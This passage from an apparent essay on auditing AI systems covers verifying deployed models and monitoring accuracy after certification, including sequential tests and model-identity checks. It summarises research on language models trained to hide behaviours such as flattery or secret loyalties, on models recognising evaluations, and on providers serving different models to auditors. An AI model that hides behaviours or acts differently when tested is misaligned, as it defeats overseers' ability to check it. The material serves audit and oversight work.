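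This is encouraging for black-box audits, but the test was fairly easy. The flaws were large, and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. Each model had only 25 inputs, whereas an X-ray can have millions of pixels. Of the reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check, mostly because the effect was real but small. GPT-6 Astra also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, so someone would have had to sort through its findings. The search for flaws didn't use any patient outcomes, so it couldn't show whether a model that behaves sensibly is still wrong about today's patients.

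In a harder test, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and not to admit them. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs, even with ten guesses. The best black-box tool, in which a second model generated many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that examined the models' internals did worse than the best black-box tool. They helped with some models, but one lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

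The result supports black-box methods, but it doesn't show that an ordinary customer's access is enough. The best tool had to send the model raw text without the usual chat format, which a chat window doesn't allow.

Neither experiment gave the auditor records of the system in use, which are probably the most valuable extra access for judging quality over time. If the hospital keeps every X-ray with the tool's answer and the software version, the auditor can draw 1,000 X-rays at random from the past twelve months, rather than testing on one day in March, and have radiologists label them. Because the sample comes from the hospital's real cases, the auditor doesn't have to wonder whether it resembles them.

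Such a sample can also reveal a fault that has already ended. About 58 of the 1,000 X-rays would come from any given three weeks. If the tool was right only 60% of the time in those weeks, the auditor would find about 23 errors among the 58 instead of the usual 5. Access to the model's parameters would not have revealed the fault if it was in the software around the model. The fault would lower the accuracy for the whole year by less than 2 points, so the auditor needs the individual answers and their dates to detect it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) likewise argues that it is harder to judge whether a benchmark is valid without results for individual questions.

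Under Annex VII, notified bodies assessing high-risk systems examine documents and data sets first, and get access to the model itself only as a last resort. That order seems about right for detecting degradation. But the annex names only the training, validation and testing data sets, so a notified body that wanted records of live use would have to rely on the provider's general duty to share necessary information during periodic audits.

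### What a snapshot audit establishes

One careful test can refute a false claim. If the invented tool gets only 880 of the 1,000 X-rays right, its accuracy on such cases is probably between 86% and 90%, and the provider will struggle to defend its declared 92%. If the tool's true accuracy is 2.5 points below the declared figure, about four in five audits of this size will detect the difference. Providers who know this have a reason to declare an honest figure.

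A good result also supports the claim that, on that day in March, this version was right in about 92% of cases like those in the sample, as judged by these radiologists. A hospital can use that to choose between two tools, especially if the auditor tested both on the hospital's own patients.

The test also gives later auditors a baseline. They can run the old X-rays again to see whether the software has changed, and test new ones to see how well it works on current patients. To make this possible, the first auditor has to keep the X-rays from the provider and record the software version, the threshold and the labelling rules.

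## Whether the audited system is the one people use

A test result from March is useful to a hospital in November only if the hospital is still running the system the auditor tested. The version number in the audit report helps to establish this, but it shows only which system the provider meant to run. In 2025, a fault sent some Claude requests to the wrong servers while the model's name stayed the same. The auditor may also have tested a different system from the one the public was using at the time.

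### Weights, configuration and product

An AI system's weights, configuration or product can change while the others stay the same. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers the model learned in training. The configuration includes standing instructions, filters, the numerical precision of the calculations, and any documents the system looks up before it answers. The product is what the user sees, such as a website with its menus, warnings and default settings.

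The provider of the hiring tool could keep the same model but quantize it, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, such as 8 instead of 16. This saves money but slightly alters the answers. Or the provider could leave the model and its configuration unchanged but show recruiters the top 10 candidates instead of the top 50. An auditor who compared only the scores would find no difference, but recruiters would no longer see the candidates ranked 11 to 50.

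An American election test led to a dispute over whether the system tested was the one people use. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes the test, which covered seven chatbots and was done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used its developer interface, through which other companies connect their software to Claude. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web interface.

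Anthropic's objection was reasonable in principle, because companies often build election safeguards into the product rather than the model. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes a 2024 trial in which election questions to Claude's chatbot triggered a pop-up that sent users to a voting-information site. Anthropic explained that it didn't train the model often enough to provide real-time information. Anthropic and Meta also told Proof News that they didn't carry their chatbots' election safeguards over to their developer interfaces. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a similar safeguard in ChatGPT, which includes registration rules, deadlines and voting locations that a nonprofit compiles with election officials. A test through the developer interface would presumably miss this safeguard.

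The nonprofit's check on the web interface matters more than the objection, though. If the results there were comparable, missing safeguards can't explain most of Claude's errors. The questions were also ones Anthropic wanted Claude to answer well. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives when, where and how to vote as examples.

The right interface to test depends on who will rely on the result. Voters mostly use the website. A company that builds a voter-information service on the developer interface may get the model without the pop-ups, so it needs the developer-interface result, which is worse. The chatbots in this test are general-purpose products, not high-risk systems, but an auditor of a high-risk system faces the same choice. If the hiring tool uses a language model through a developer interface, the chatbot's good results are little evidence of how well the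 tool performs.

### Comparing outputs

The simplest way to check whether the software is still the one audited is to run the old X-rays again and compare the answers with those from the first audit. The auditor can do this without the provider's help. Even one different answer needs explaining. If all 1,000 answers match, the software could still have changed in a way that affects up to about 0.3% of similar images.

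Language models vary their answers, so comparing them takes statistics. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect one sample of answers from a trusted reference copy of a model and another from the service they want to check. Their test measures how closely two answers agree by counting the positions at which both have the same token or character. It then calculates a distance, D:

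D = (average agreement within the reference sample) + (average agreement within the service's sample) − 2 × (average agreement between the samples)

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The reference model chooses A 70% of the time and the service chooses it 50% of the time. Two reference answers agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), two answers from the service agree 50% of the time, and one answer from each also agree 50% of the time. D is therefore 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50, or 0.08. If both chose A equally often, D would be zero apart from chance. The auditor can estimate how large D can get by chance by shuffling the answers between the two samples many times and recalculating D each time.

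In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had published. Some differed as much as if the company had swapped in an entirely different model. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed this and did not share the results with any of the companies before publication.)

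Two endpoints can give different answers without one being worse. On a programming task, the distance between two endpoints' answers explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports weaker results with the same test. For smaller models, the test detected the 8-bit version less than 20% of the time. For larger models, it failed when only one answer in five came from the 8-bit version. Ordinary accuracy tests did no better at detecting quantization. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test before quantization and 77.8% afterwards. The small difference also suggests that users lost little, at least on questions of that kind.

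Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper way to detect change. At temperature zero, a language model normally starts its answer to a given input with the same token every time. But for some inputs, which the researchers call border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny fluctuations in the calculation determine which one comes out. Even a very small change to the model tends to break the tie, so that the same token comes out every time.

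The auditor finds border inputs by sending short random inputs three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. It records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a baseline. A later check needs only three answers to each, or 15 requests. If an input has two equally likely answers, all three will match by chance 25% of the time. This happens for all five inputs only about once in 1,000 checks (0.25⁵), so matching answers on all five are strong evidence of a change.

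The third test is for resellers, which sell access to other companies' models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 24 endpoints at three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues warn that passing their checks in one period doesn't establish that an endpoint will stay consistent. A provider that bought cheap access for its hiring tool from such a reseller could be running a very different model from the one it tested.

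Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, identify a language model by the choices it tends to favour when asked to pick a number, a letter or a colour, since these differ between models. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source, usually the model's official service.

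| Test | Requests per check | Cost | Performance in controlled tests | Findings on commercial services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 200 to 250 | Under $1 per check | Median power of 77% | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the published weights |
| Chauvin and colleagues | 15 | About $0.52 a year for hourly checks | Score of 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect | 8 of 53 endpoints changed within 23 days |
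| Miao and colleagues | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048 per check | Right more than 99.5% of the time for four models | No resellers tested |

The 99.5% figure is weak evidence about false alarms. For each of the four models, the researchers averaged results over 16 cases, and the reseller was honest in just one of the 16. A false-alarm rate of 5% would lower that average by only 0.3 percentage points.

Chauvin and colleagues found eight changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. That is nearly three times the rate in the earlier study of 189 endpoints, though over a much shorter period. At least one change was a real replacement. The host's public change log shows that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. The method doesn't work on every endpoint. The researchers found border inputs for only 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched,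 and the method failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, which includes the first token.

All three tests examine only outputs, so none can establish with certainty whether the weights or the configuration changed. Miao and colleagues kept the same model and changed only its settings. Instructions to answer in lowercase or in a particular format caused the test to flag DeepSeek Flash in at least 99% of audits, but the test never flagged some larger changes to the settings of DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The sensitivity may be useful to an auditor of a finished product, because a bad instruction can harm a hiring tool's rankings as much as a new model can. But after a flag, the auditor would still have to ask the provider what changed.

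An auditor of a closed model usually has no trusted copy of it, so they have to compare it with the official service or with answers saved at the first audit. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), many existing checks assume access that hosted services don't give. The paper proposes a method that relies only on the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show to users.

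### Proof with the provider's help

The easiest check that uses the provider's help is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single weight changes the code, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code. A notified body could include the hash of a high-risk system's model in the certificate, which already has to identify the system. A hospital that runs the system on its own computers could then compare its copy's hash with the one in the certificate to see whether its engineers had modified the model.

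For an online hiring tool, a matching hash shows that the provider has a copy of the certified file, but not that this file produced a particular set of rankings. Secure hardware can provide that evidence. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that the machine's operator can't read or tamper with. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, of what it has loaded.

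Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to connect an audit to later use:

1. The auditor loads encrypted test questions and test software into the sealed area, and the provider loads its encrypted model. Neither sees the other's material.
2. The hardware runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the model and the test to the result.
3. When a customer later uses the service, another sealed area loads the model only if its hash matches the record. Each answer comes with a signature linking it to the audited model and its score.

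This also protects against honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

The prototype ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors, which cost 21.7 times as much as using a graphics chip, and the sealed area roughly doubled the cost again. Newer graphics chips have built-in secure areas. When Cai and colleagues ran a similar model in one, total output fell by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, and the first word took 9% to 16% longer to arrive. Cost is therefore no longer the main obstacle, at least for models that fit on one chip. But the provider has to cooperate, everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found attacks on such hardware.

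An auditor should also check which model the record covers. The design by Schnabl and colleagues lets a provider have a quantized version audited and then deploy the original. The signatures prove that the quantized version was made from the original, but not that the two perform equally well. In the prototype, the quantized model got 51.4% of general-knowledge questions right and the original got 58.9%, though they also ran with different context sizes.

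Proofs of computation let customers rely on mathematics instead of trusting a manufacturer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced the answer from the given input. Customers can check a proof in seconds or less, but making one takes much longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a proving time of nearly 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters processing one prompt of 2,048 tokens.

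Proving time is falling quickly. *Sable* (2026) describes a system that needs 40 to 64 times less of it per parameter and token than that one. The improvement comes partly from better hardware, and the system doesn't hide the weights. Attestable, the fastest system that Xia and colleagues list, handles 53 tokens per second with a 31-billion-parameter model. They caution that the figures they compare come from different hardware and security levels.

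Another way to save time is to prove only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that reveals the values along a path through the network. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the method commits to the whole computation in about 6 milliseconds, and a customer can check the proof in 12 milliseconds. The older system needed 388 seconds to make a full proof.

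How much a partial proof establishes depends on the number of checks. If a share s of the computation is wrong and the proof covers k randomly chosen pieces, the chance of missing every wrong piece is (1 − s)ᵏ. With a tenth of the computation wrong and 50 checks, that chance is about 0.5%. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) uses many more checks, because a dishonest provider could make proofs repeatedly until one passed. Even so, its default settings guarantee detection only when at least half of the computation in a category is wrong. Lowering that threshold to a tenth would take 2,073 checks instead of 315 and multiply the work of proving by about 6.6. One proof for a small model with 0.6 billion parameters already took 450 seconds on a graphics chip.

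In Song's design, the provider commits to the numerical precision and the hidden instructions as well as the weights, so a proof can expose a change in any of these. But the first version leaves out content from other models, such as separate filters, and it can't show that information from outside tools is true. A chatbot with last year's voting deadlines in its database could therefore give a wrong answer with a valid proof.

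The AI Act doesn't require any provider to use secure hardware or proofs of computation. For now, customers who want either would have to ask for it in their contracts.

### Answers given only to auditors

Cai and colleagues consider a provider that cheats much as Volkswagen did, using the advertised model for test questions it recognises and a cheaper one for everyone else. They describe this as a possibility and don't accuse any company of it. Published benchmarks are the most vulnerable because providers know the questions. Miao and colleagues also caution that the requests in an audit may not represent ordinary service.

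Unannounced queries from ordinary customer accounts make selective treatment harder, especially if the questions are new and resemble real ones, because the provider doesn't know which requests are tests. If it sends a fifth of all requests to a cheaper model, about 50 of an auditor's 250 requests will go there. The auditor may also be able to estimate the share of requests sent to the cheaper model. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, in which half the requests went to a substitute model, the typical error in this estimate was about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and 3 points with 1,000. The simulations assumed that the share was the same for every question.

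It also helps if the auditor has information that the provider lacks. Suppose the hiring tool's provider raises older applicants' scores whenever it suspects an audit, so that the tool looks fair. An auditor with its own expert judgements of the same CVs might notice that some weak applicants had scored too high. This check wouldn't expose a provider that gave auditors a more accurate model than the one people use.

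Answers that customers have already received are better evidence. The auditor could ask ten employers for 50 CVs each, along with the scores the tool gave those CVs last week, and submit the same CVs from its own account. If the tool normally gives the same CV the same score but the auditor gets different scores, the provider has to explain why. The provider can't improve the employers' scores for the audit because the employers already have them. The auditor would need a lawful way to obtain the CVs, and should make the comparison before a routine update changes the scores. Attestations and proofs attached to every answer serve a similar purpose by letting customers check their own answers.

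Some models can also often distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on this task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### The same system can get worse

Proof that the system in use is the one that was audited does not show that it still works as well as before. Suppose the hash of a casino's face-recognition model matches its certificate, and secure hardware confirms that this model processed every face. The system will still miss more gamblers as the photographs in its database get older.

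Identity checks can still help an auditor explain a fall in accuracy. If the hiring tool ranks recent applicants less accurately and its model and configuration haven't changed, the likely cause is drift, and the provider may need newer training data. If the system did change, the auditor can ask what the provider or its supplier altered and test the old version on the same applications. Whether a high-risk system changed also matters legally, since only a change to the system can count as a substantial modification. But the auditor can look for a cause only after someone has measured accuracy on recent cases and found that it fell.

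## How an audit could be extended to detect degradation

To notice a fall in accuracy, somebody has to keep measuring accuracy after the audit, and an auditor can arrange this at the first visit. The provider of the invented chest X-ray tool declares an accuracy of 92%, so the figure to watch is an error rate of 8%. A workable arrangement would have five parts:

1. A recorded configuration. For every X-ray, a log shows which model, threshold and settings produced the answer.
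2. A secret test set. Each month the auditor runs the same labelled X-rays through the tool. If the tool runs on the provider's servers, the provider receives these images and could train on them, so the auditor replaces a quarter of them every three months.
3. A random sample of live cases. Each week the auditor picks 100 of the hospital's X-rays, and radiologists who haven't seen the tool's answers label them. Later diagnoses correct the labels where necessary.
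4. An alarm rule that everyone accepts in advance, so that nobody can look at the results and then decide that the fall is too small to matter.
5. An agreed response. The contract names who investigates, how quickly, and what the hospital does in the meantime.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) lists three parts of any monitoring system: the criterion, the data and the statistical test. An auditor also needs the configuration record to find what caused a fall in quality. The auditor needs the agreed response to an alarm as well, because the alarm alone does not fix the problem.

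The test set reveals changes to the software, but only the live sample reveals drift. The provider shouldn't know which live cases the auditor will check. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) suggests that the auditor choose the cases in advance and publish a sealed code that fixes the choice without revealing it. When the auditor later opens the code, anyone can confirm that the auditor didn't pick cases to suit a conclusion. In deVadoss's simulations, a system failed 6% of the time, above the limit of 5%. When it recognised every test case and failed 60% less often on those, it passed 74% of audits. With sealed selection, it passed 0.2%.

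Live sampling matters most where no doctor checks the tool's work. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses tools that would report normal X-rays without a radiologist, and suggests a continuing audit in which radiologists also report a random selection of those X-rays.

### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

The obvious alarm rule, a standard significance test every month, would give a hospital a false alarm about every other year, and the hospital would soon stop reacting to alarms. At the usual 5% level, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong. Over twelve independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. *Detection of data drift and outliers affecting machine learning model performance* (2020) gives a figure of about 98% for 81 independent tests.

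The auditor could use a stricter significance level, such as 5% divided by twelve. That solves the problem of false alarms, but with about 430 cases a month, the test would detect a rise in errors from 8% to 10% in only about one month in eight. Each test also uses only that month's data, so four slightly bad months in a row might not trigger an alarm.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) reports simulations in which continuously checking an ordinary confidence bound soon pushed the false-alarm rate above the allowed 10%. Dividing that allowance among the checks made detection slower. The paper recommends a sequential test, which lets the auditor check the results after every case and stop at any time.

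### Betting on errors

One kind of sequential test works like a bet. The auditor starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and bets that the tool makes more errors than its provider declared. After each labelled case, the auditor multiplies the capital by

1 + λ(x − 0.08)

where x is 1 if the tool was wrong and 0 if it was right, and λ is the size of the bet. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, use bets of this form for any measurement between 0 and 1.

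If the true error rate is 8%, the average multiplier is exactly 1 whatever λ is, so the bet is fair. The capital may still grow by chance, but the probability that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20. If the auditor raises an alarm at that level, the chance of ever raising a false one is therefore at most 5%, even with daily checks for ten years.

The best λ depends on how much the error rate rises. For a rise from 8% to 10%, it is (0.10 − 0.08) / (0.08 × 0.92), or about 0.27. Each error then multiplies the capital by 1.25 and each correct answer by 0.978. Over 100 cases, the capital grows by 29% if there are 10 errors and shrinks by 21% if there are 8.

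At an error rate of 10%, the logarithm of the capital rises by about 0.0025 per case on average. It has to rise by 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20), so detection takes roughly 1,200 labelled cases if monitoring begins when the fault does. If the error rate rises to 12% instead, the best λ is 0.54 and detection takes roughly 310 cases.

At 100 labelled cases a week, detecting the smaller fault would take about 12 weeks and detecting the larger one about 3. At the hospital with 60,000 X-rays a year, the smaller fault would cause about 280 extra wrong answers in 12 weeks. These are averages, and detection times vary widely by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1,000 cases for the smaller fault.

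The auditor doesn't know the size of the fault in advance but can split the capital between two values of λ. Giving each value half the capital delays the alarm by about 270 cases for a rise to 10%, and by about 70 for a rise to 12%.

The 5% guarantee depends on the 8% starting error rate being right. If 2% of the labels are wrong at random, a healthy tool appears to make errors in 9.7% of cases, and the bet will eventually raise an alarm because of the labelling errors. The auditor should therefore measure the starting error rate with the same labelling procedure and allow for error in that measurement. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test allows for it by raising an alarm only when the error rate exceeds the original one by more than an agreed tolerance.

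### Faults that start later

Most faults will begin some time after monitoring starts. The capital shrinks while the tool works properly, so it has to recover before it can reach 20 and trigger the alarm. After a year of good results (5,200 cases), the capital in the bet for a 10% error rate will typically be below 0.00001. If errors then rise to 10%, the alarm will take about 6,000 more cases, which is more than a year.

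*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) solves this by starting a new bet at every case and adding up the capital of all the bets. The auditor only has to store this total. After each case, the auditor adds 1 to it for the new bet and multiplies the result by the same factor as before. Older bets may have lost nearly all their capital by the time a fault begins, but a new bet starts at that case.

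The guarantee is now that, with an alarm level of A, the average time to the first false alarm is at least A cases. A level of 20 would guarantee an average of only 20 cases, so the level has to be much higher. Ten years of monitoring at 100 cases a week comes to 52,000 cases, so a level of 52,000 gives an average of at least ten years. Saha and Ramdas add that the chance of a false alarm within the first m cases is at most m/A, so the chance in the first year is at most 10%.

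The delays in this table are approximate averages, counted in labelled cases after the fault begins, with λ set for each fault.

| Method | False alarms | Errors rise to 10% | Errors rise to 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet; fault present from the start | At most a 5% chance, ever | 1,200 | 310 |
| One bet; fault begins after a year | At most a 5% chance, ever | 6,000 | 4,900 |
| New bet at every case; alarm at 52,000 | Ten years or more, on average, before the first | 1,700 | 600 |
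| New bet at every case; alarm at 520,000 | At most a 5% chance in five years | 2,600 | 850 |

The last row matches the longest certificate available for an Annex I system. An auditor who wants a limit on false alarms that never expires can give later bets smaller and smaller stakes. Saha and Ramdas show that the extra delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time before the fault.

A provider with many customers has to plan for more false alarms. If 50 hospitals each run the third method, there could be up to five false alarms in the first year even if every tool works perfectly. Pooling the hospitals' cases would avoid this, but could hide a fault at one of them.

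### Monitoring in hospitals

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their method on simulated data and standard image collections, not on a tool in use. Hospitals that monitor real tools mostly use simpler methods.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it built for its own use. Together they run more than 10,000 times a week. Automated alerts go out daily, staff look at trends weekly, and each algorithm gets a yearly review.

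Some of the most useful findings came from counting how often each algorithm ran per week. For two algorithms, the count dropped to zero. In one case, somebody had changed the label on a type of scan, so the software stopped sending those scans to the algorithm. In the other, a change in the technical systems had blocked the images. Doctors were no longer getting results from either algorithm, but a test set would not have revealed the problem because neither algorithm had become less accurate.

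Another fault took longer to understand. An algorithm that outlines blood vessels in the head and neck kept failing on scans from a new type of scanner. Specialists then had to start from scratch, which raised the typical turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. They reported the failures one at a time, and each looked different. Only the yearly review showed that very large images and thin slices were the cause.

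The Mayo Clinic monitors itself, so this isn't a third-party audit. Most of its automatic checks track use and technical failures, and Cook and colleagues say a person is still needed to find outputs that are complete but wrong. The case still shows that an auditor should ask for run counts and failure logs, which take almost no effort to collect.

### Monitoring without correct answers

*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* notes that checking a tool's answers against manual labels takes radiologists a lot of work, and proposes comparing them with the answers of a group of other models. Disagreement suggests that the tool's answer may be wrong. But if all the models were trained on similar images, they may make the same mistake.

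A British trial shows how much label-free monitoring can achieve. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on stored images at two groups of public hospitals. The system processed images inside each hospital and shared only summary results. It watched three things: whether the images looked unusual, how often each tool reported each finding, and how often human readers agreed with the tool. (Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the monitoring platform.)

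The system flagged 78 of 898 images at one site as unusual, and about 90% of these had real quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient. It also raised four alarms about how often the tools reported a particular finding. Some of these alarms may have been due to chance, because each chart used to monitor the findings had a false-alarm rate of about 5% and the researchers did not correct for running many charts. The charts were designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a finding and could easily have missed smaller changes.

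At the other site, readers agreed with the tools more and more over ten sessions. That could mean they had learned when to trust the tools, or that they had stopped checking. Without correct answers, the researchers couldn't tell which.

They also lost the other site's data on images and tool outputs, because the platform deleted raw data after 30 days, before they tried to extract it. An audit plan should state how long to keep such data. The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs would also be too short if a hospital learns after a year that a patient had a tumour.

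Neither supplier updated its tool during the trial, and the researchers did not measure accuracy. The trial shows that hospitals can run such a system without sharing patients' images, but not whether the system would detect a real fall in accuracy.

More mathematical methods have a similar weakness. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) trains a second model to estimate when the first one is making large errors, then tests whether such errors are becoming more common. This can limit false alarms as long as the second model doesn't flag correct answers more often than it did before release, but an auditor can't check that without labels. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) develops a label-free alarm for models that keep adjusting themselves in use. The paper stresses that the alarm must react quickly to real faults as well as provide a guarantee against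 false alarms, and it modifies the test to make it faster.

An auditor can compare versions of a language model. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a test that gives the same prompts to an original model and a later one, scores both models' answers for a chosen behaviour, and checks whether the scores differ by more than an agreed amount. This could suit a general-purpose model or a hiring tool built on one. But the auditor needs continued access to the original model, and a difference in behaviour may be an improvement.

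Auditors can detect some faults only by comparing a tool's answers with correct ones. Suppose new medical guidelines reclassify a small shadow on the lung from "can wait" to "urgent". The X-rays look the same and the tool gives the same answers as before, but more of those answers are now wrong. Inputs can also change visibly without a serious loss of accuracy. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's experiments, a model read distorted images of handwritten digits. Only one of the distortions they tried, moving the digit within the image, consistently caused a serious loss of accuracy, although it looked the least harmful to a person.

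Label-free alarms are therefore best used to decide when to label more cases. If the images suddenly look different, the auditor can ask for 300 labels that week instead of 100.

### Conformity as a rate

The monitoring described so far needs a claim to test, and "appropriate accuracy" is too vague. In October 2026, deVadoss proposed defining conformity as a failure rate with a stated confidence, scope and expiry. For the X-ray tool, a claim might read: "Version 4.2 is wrong in fewer than 10% of cases at hospitals like this one, with 97.5% confidence, for the next 60,000 X-rays." An audit that found 80 errors in 1,000 cases would narrowly support this claim. The claim would expire after 60,000 X-rays, or earlier if somebody changed the configuration or the alarm sounded.

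A company could manipulate any part of such a claim, so deVadoss suggests safeguards. One is a penalty for declaring an easier mix of cases than the system really gets. The penalty grows with the difference between the declared mix and the real one. In simulated cases where the true failure rate was too high, companies wrongly obtained certification 46% of the time without a penalty and 0.2% of the time with a strong one.

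If a system loses its certification and reapplies many times, a bad version may eventually pass by luck. In a simulation of 24 applications in which some versions were exactly at the failure limit, using the same test each time wrongly certified at least one version in 23% of runs. Halving the allowed error after each application reduced that to 1% of runs, but then only 21% of the acceptable versions passed.

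The proposal also lets auditors calculate how many cases they need to protect small groups. Suppose a system fails 15% of the time, three times the limit, for a group that makes up 1% of patients, and 2% of the time for everyone else. An audit of 400 cases would pass the system 85% of the time. A separate guarantee for the group would require about 31,200 cases in an ordinary random sample, but far fewer if auditors deliberately sampled more patients from that group.

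deVadoss contrasts this with the AI Act, which in his view treats conformity as a fixed property, with no stated confidence or expiry. The criticism is fair on confidence but too strong on expiry, because notified bodies' certificates last at most four or five years. It fits internal control better, since the provider's own assessment has no end date. His suggestion that any change to the configuration should count as a substantial modification is also stricter than the Act, which allows planned changes. Under his rule, a provider that retrained its tool every month would need a new assessment every month.

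All the evidence comes from simulations with invented numbers, and the paper does not consider wrong or late labels. The idea is still useful because, given a rate with a confidence level, the auditor knows what to measure and when the provider has failed.

### Reports that cover a period

Financial auditors already distinguish between checking a company's procedures on a single date and checking them over a period. Many software companies give customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the company's controls, the procedures it uses to prevent or catch mistakes, in areas such as security and confidentiality. A Type I report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

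If the X-ray tool's provider promises to test every update before release, a Type I auditor reads the procedure and confirms that it existed on 30 June. A Type II auditor lists all the past year's updates, picks a sample and asks for the test record for each update in it. If the provider skipped the test for two of those updates, the report lists them as exceptions.

A Type II report would be a clear improvement on a snapshot audit of procedures, but it is limited as a check on quality because, like other audits of procedures, it doesn't measure the tool itself. It also covers only a past period, so a report on the year to June that a hospital receives in August doesn't cover July. Companies often fill such gaps with a letter of their own.

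A period report on an AI system could cover results as well as procedures. It would list every version that ran, the weekly error rates on live cases, every alarm, and the provider's response to each alarm. Brundage and colleagues call for "living assessments, not stale PDFs", and a yearly report with an alarm running between editions would partly meet that goal. Another possible model is American mammography, where, according to *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, a federal quality programme continually reviews providers' equipment, staff, image quality and practices.

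### Obstacles

The provider depends on the hospital to learn which patients turned out to have a tumour, and on employers to learn which of the people they hired did well. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done. Article 72 doesn't give the provider a right to outcome data, so a contract has to. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test can process labels in delayed batches, but if a diagnosis takes a year, an alarm based on it comes at least a year after the fault. The weekly sample therefore starts with radiologists' opinions.

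Data protection law still applies under Article 2(7) of the Act (consolidated text from Osborne Clarke), and X-rays are health data, which get special protection. The easiest solution is to keep the images in the hospital, where its radiologists can label the sample and send the auditor only the date, the software version and whether the tool was right. Someone independent should relabel a few of the images, since a hospital that chose the tool may judge it leniently.

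Trade secrets are a smaller problem than in other kinds of audit, because live sampling requires the tool's answers and a version identifier, but not the model or its source code. The provider may be more worried that customers will see when the tool has performed poorly for a month.

The main burden is the radiologists' time. If labelling an X-ray takes five minutes, 100 a week comes to about 430 hours a year, or roughly a quarter of a full-time job. A large hospital could spare that time, but a clinic with 20 X-rays a week would have to label all of them and still need more than a year to detect a rise to 10%. Small users will have to pool their results with similar clinics and accept that a fault at one of them may go unnoticed.

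Somebody also has to act on an alarm, and the agreed response should depend on how far the tool's performance has fallen. deVadoss compares the failures that withdrawing a tool avoids with the drawbacks of the fallback, and points out that a decision based on incident counts alone will always favour withdrawal. If the X-ray tool's error rate rises from 8% to 10%, switching it off and reading X-rays in order of arrival could leave urgent patients waiting longer than the slightly worse tool would. A rise to 30% would more likely justify switching it off.

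A provider may hesitate to set up an alarm, because if the alarm went off under a rule the provider had accepted in advance, it would be hard to deny having reason to act under Article 20. Without an alarm, the provider can more easily say that it didn't know. Customers, notified bodies or the law would have to remove that advantage by requiring an alarm.

### Openings in the law

The AI Act already allows much of this. Apart from contracts, the options below apply only to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models.

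| Opening | What it could add | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|
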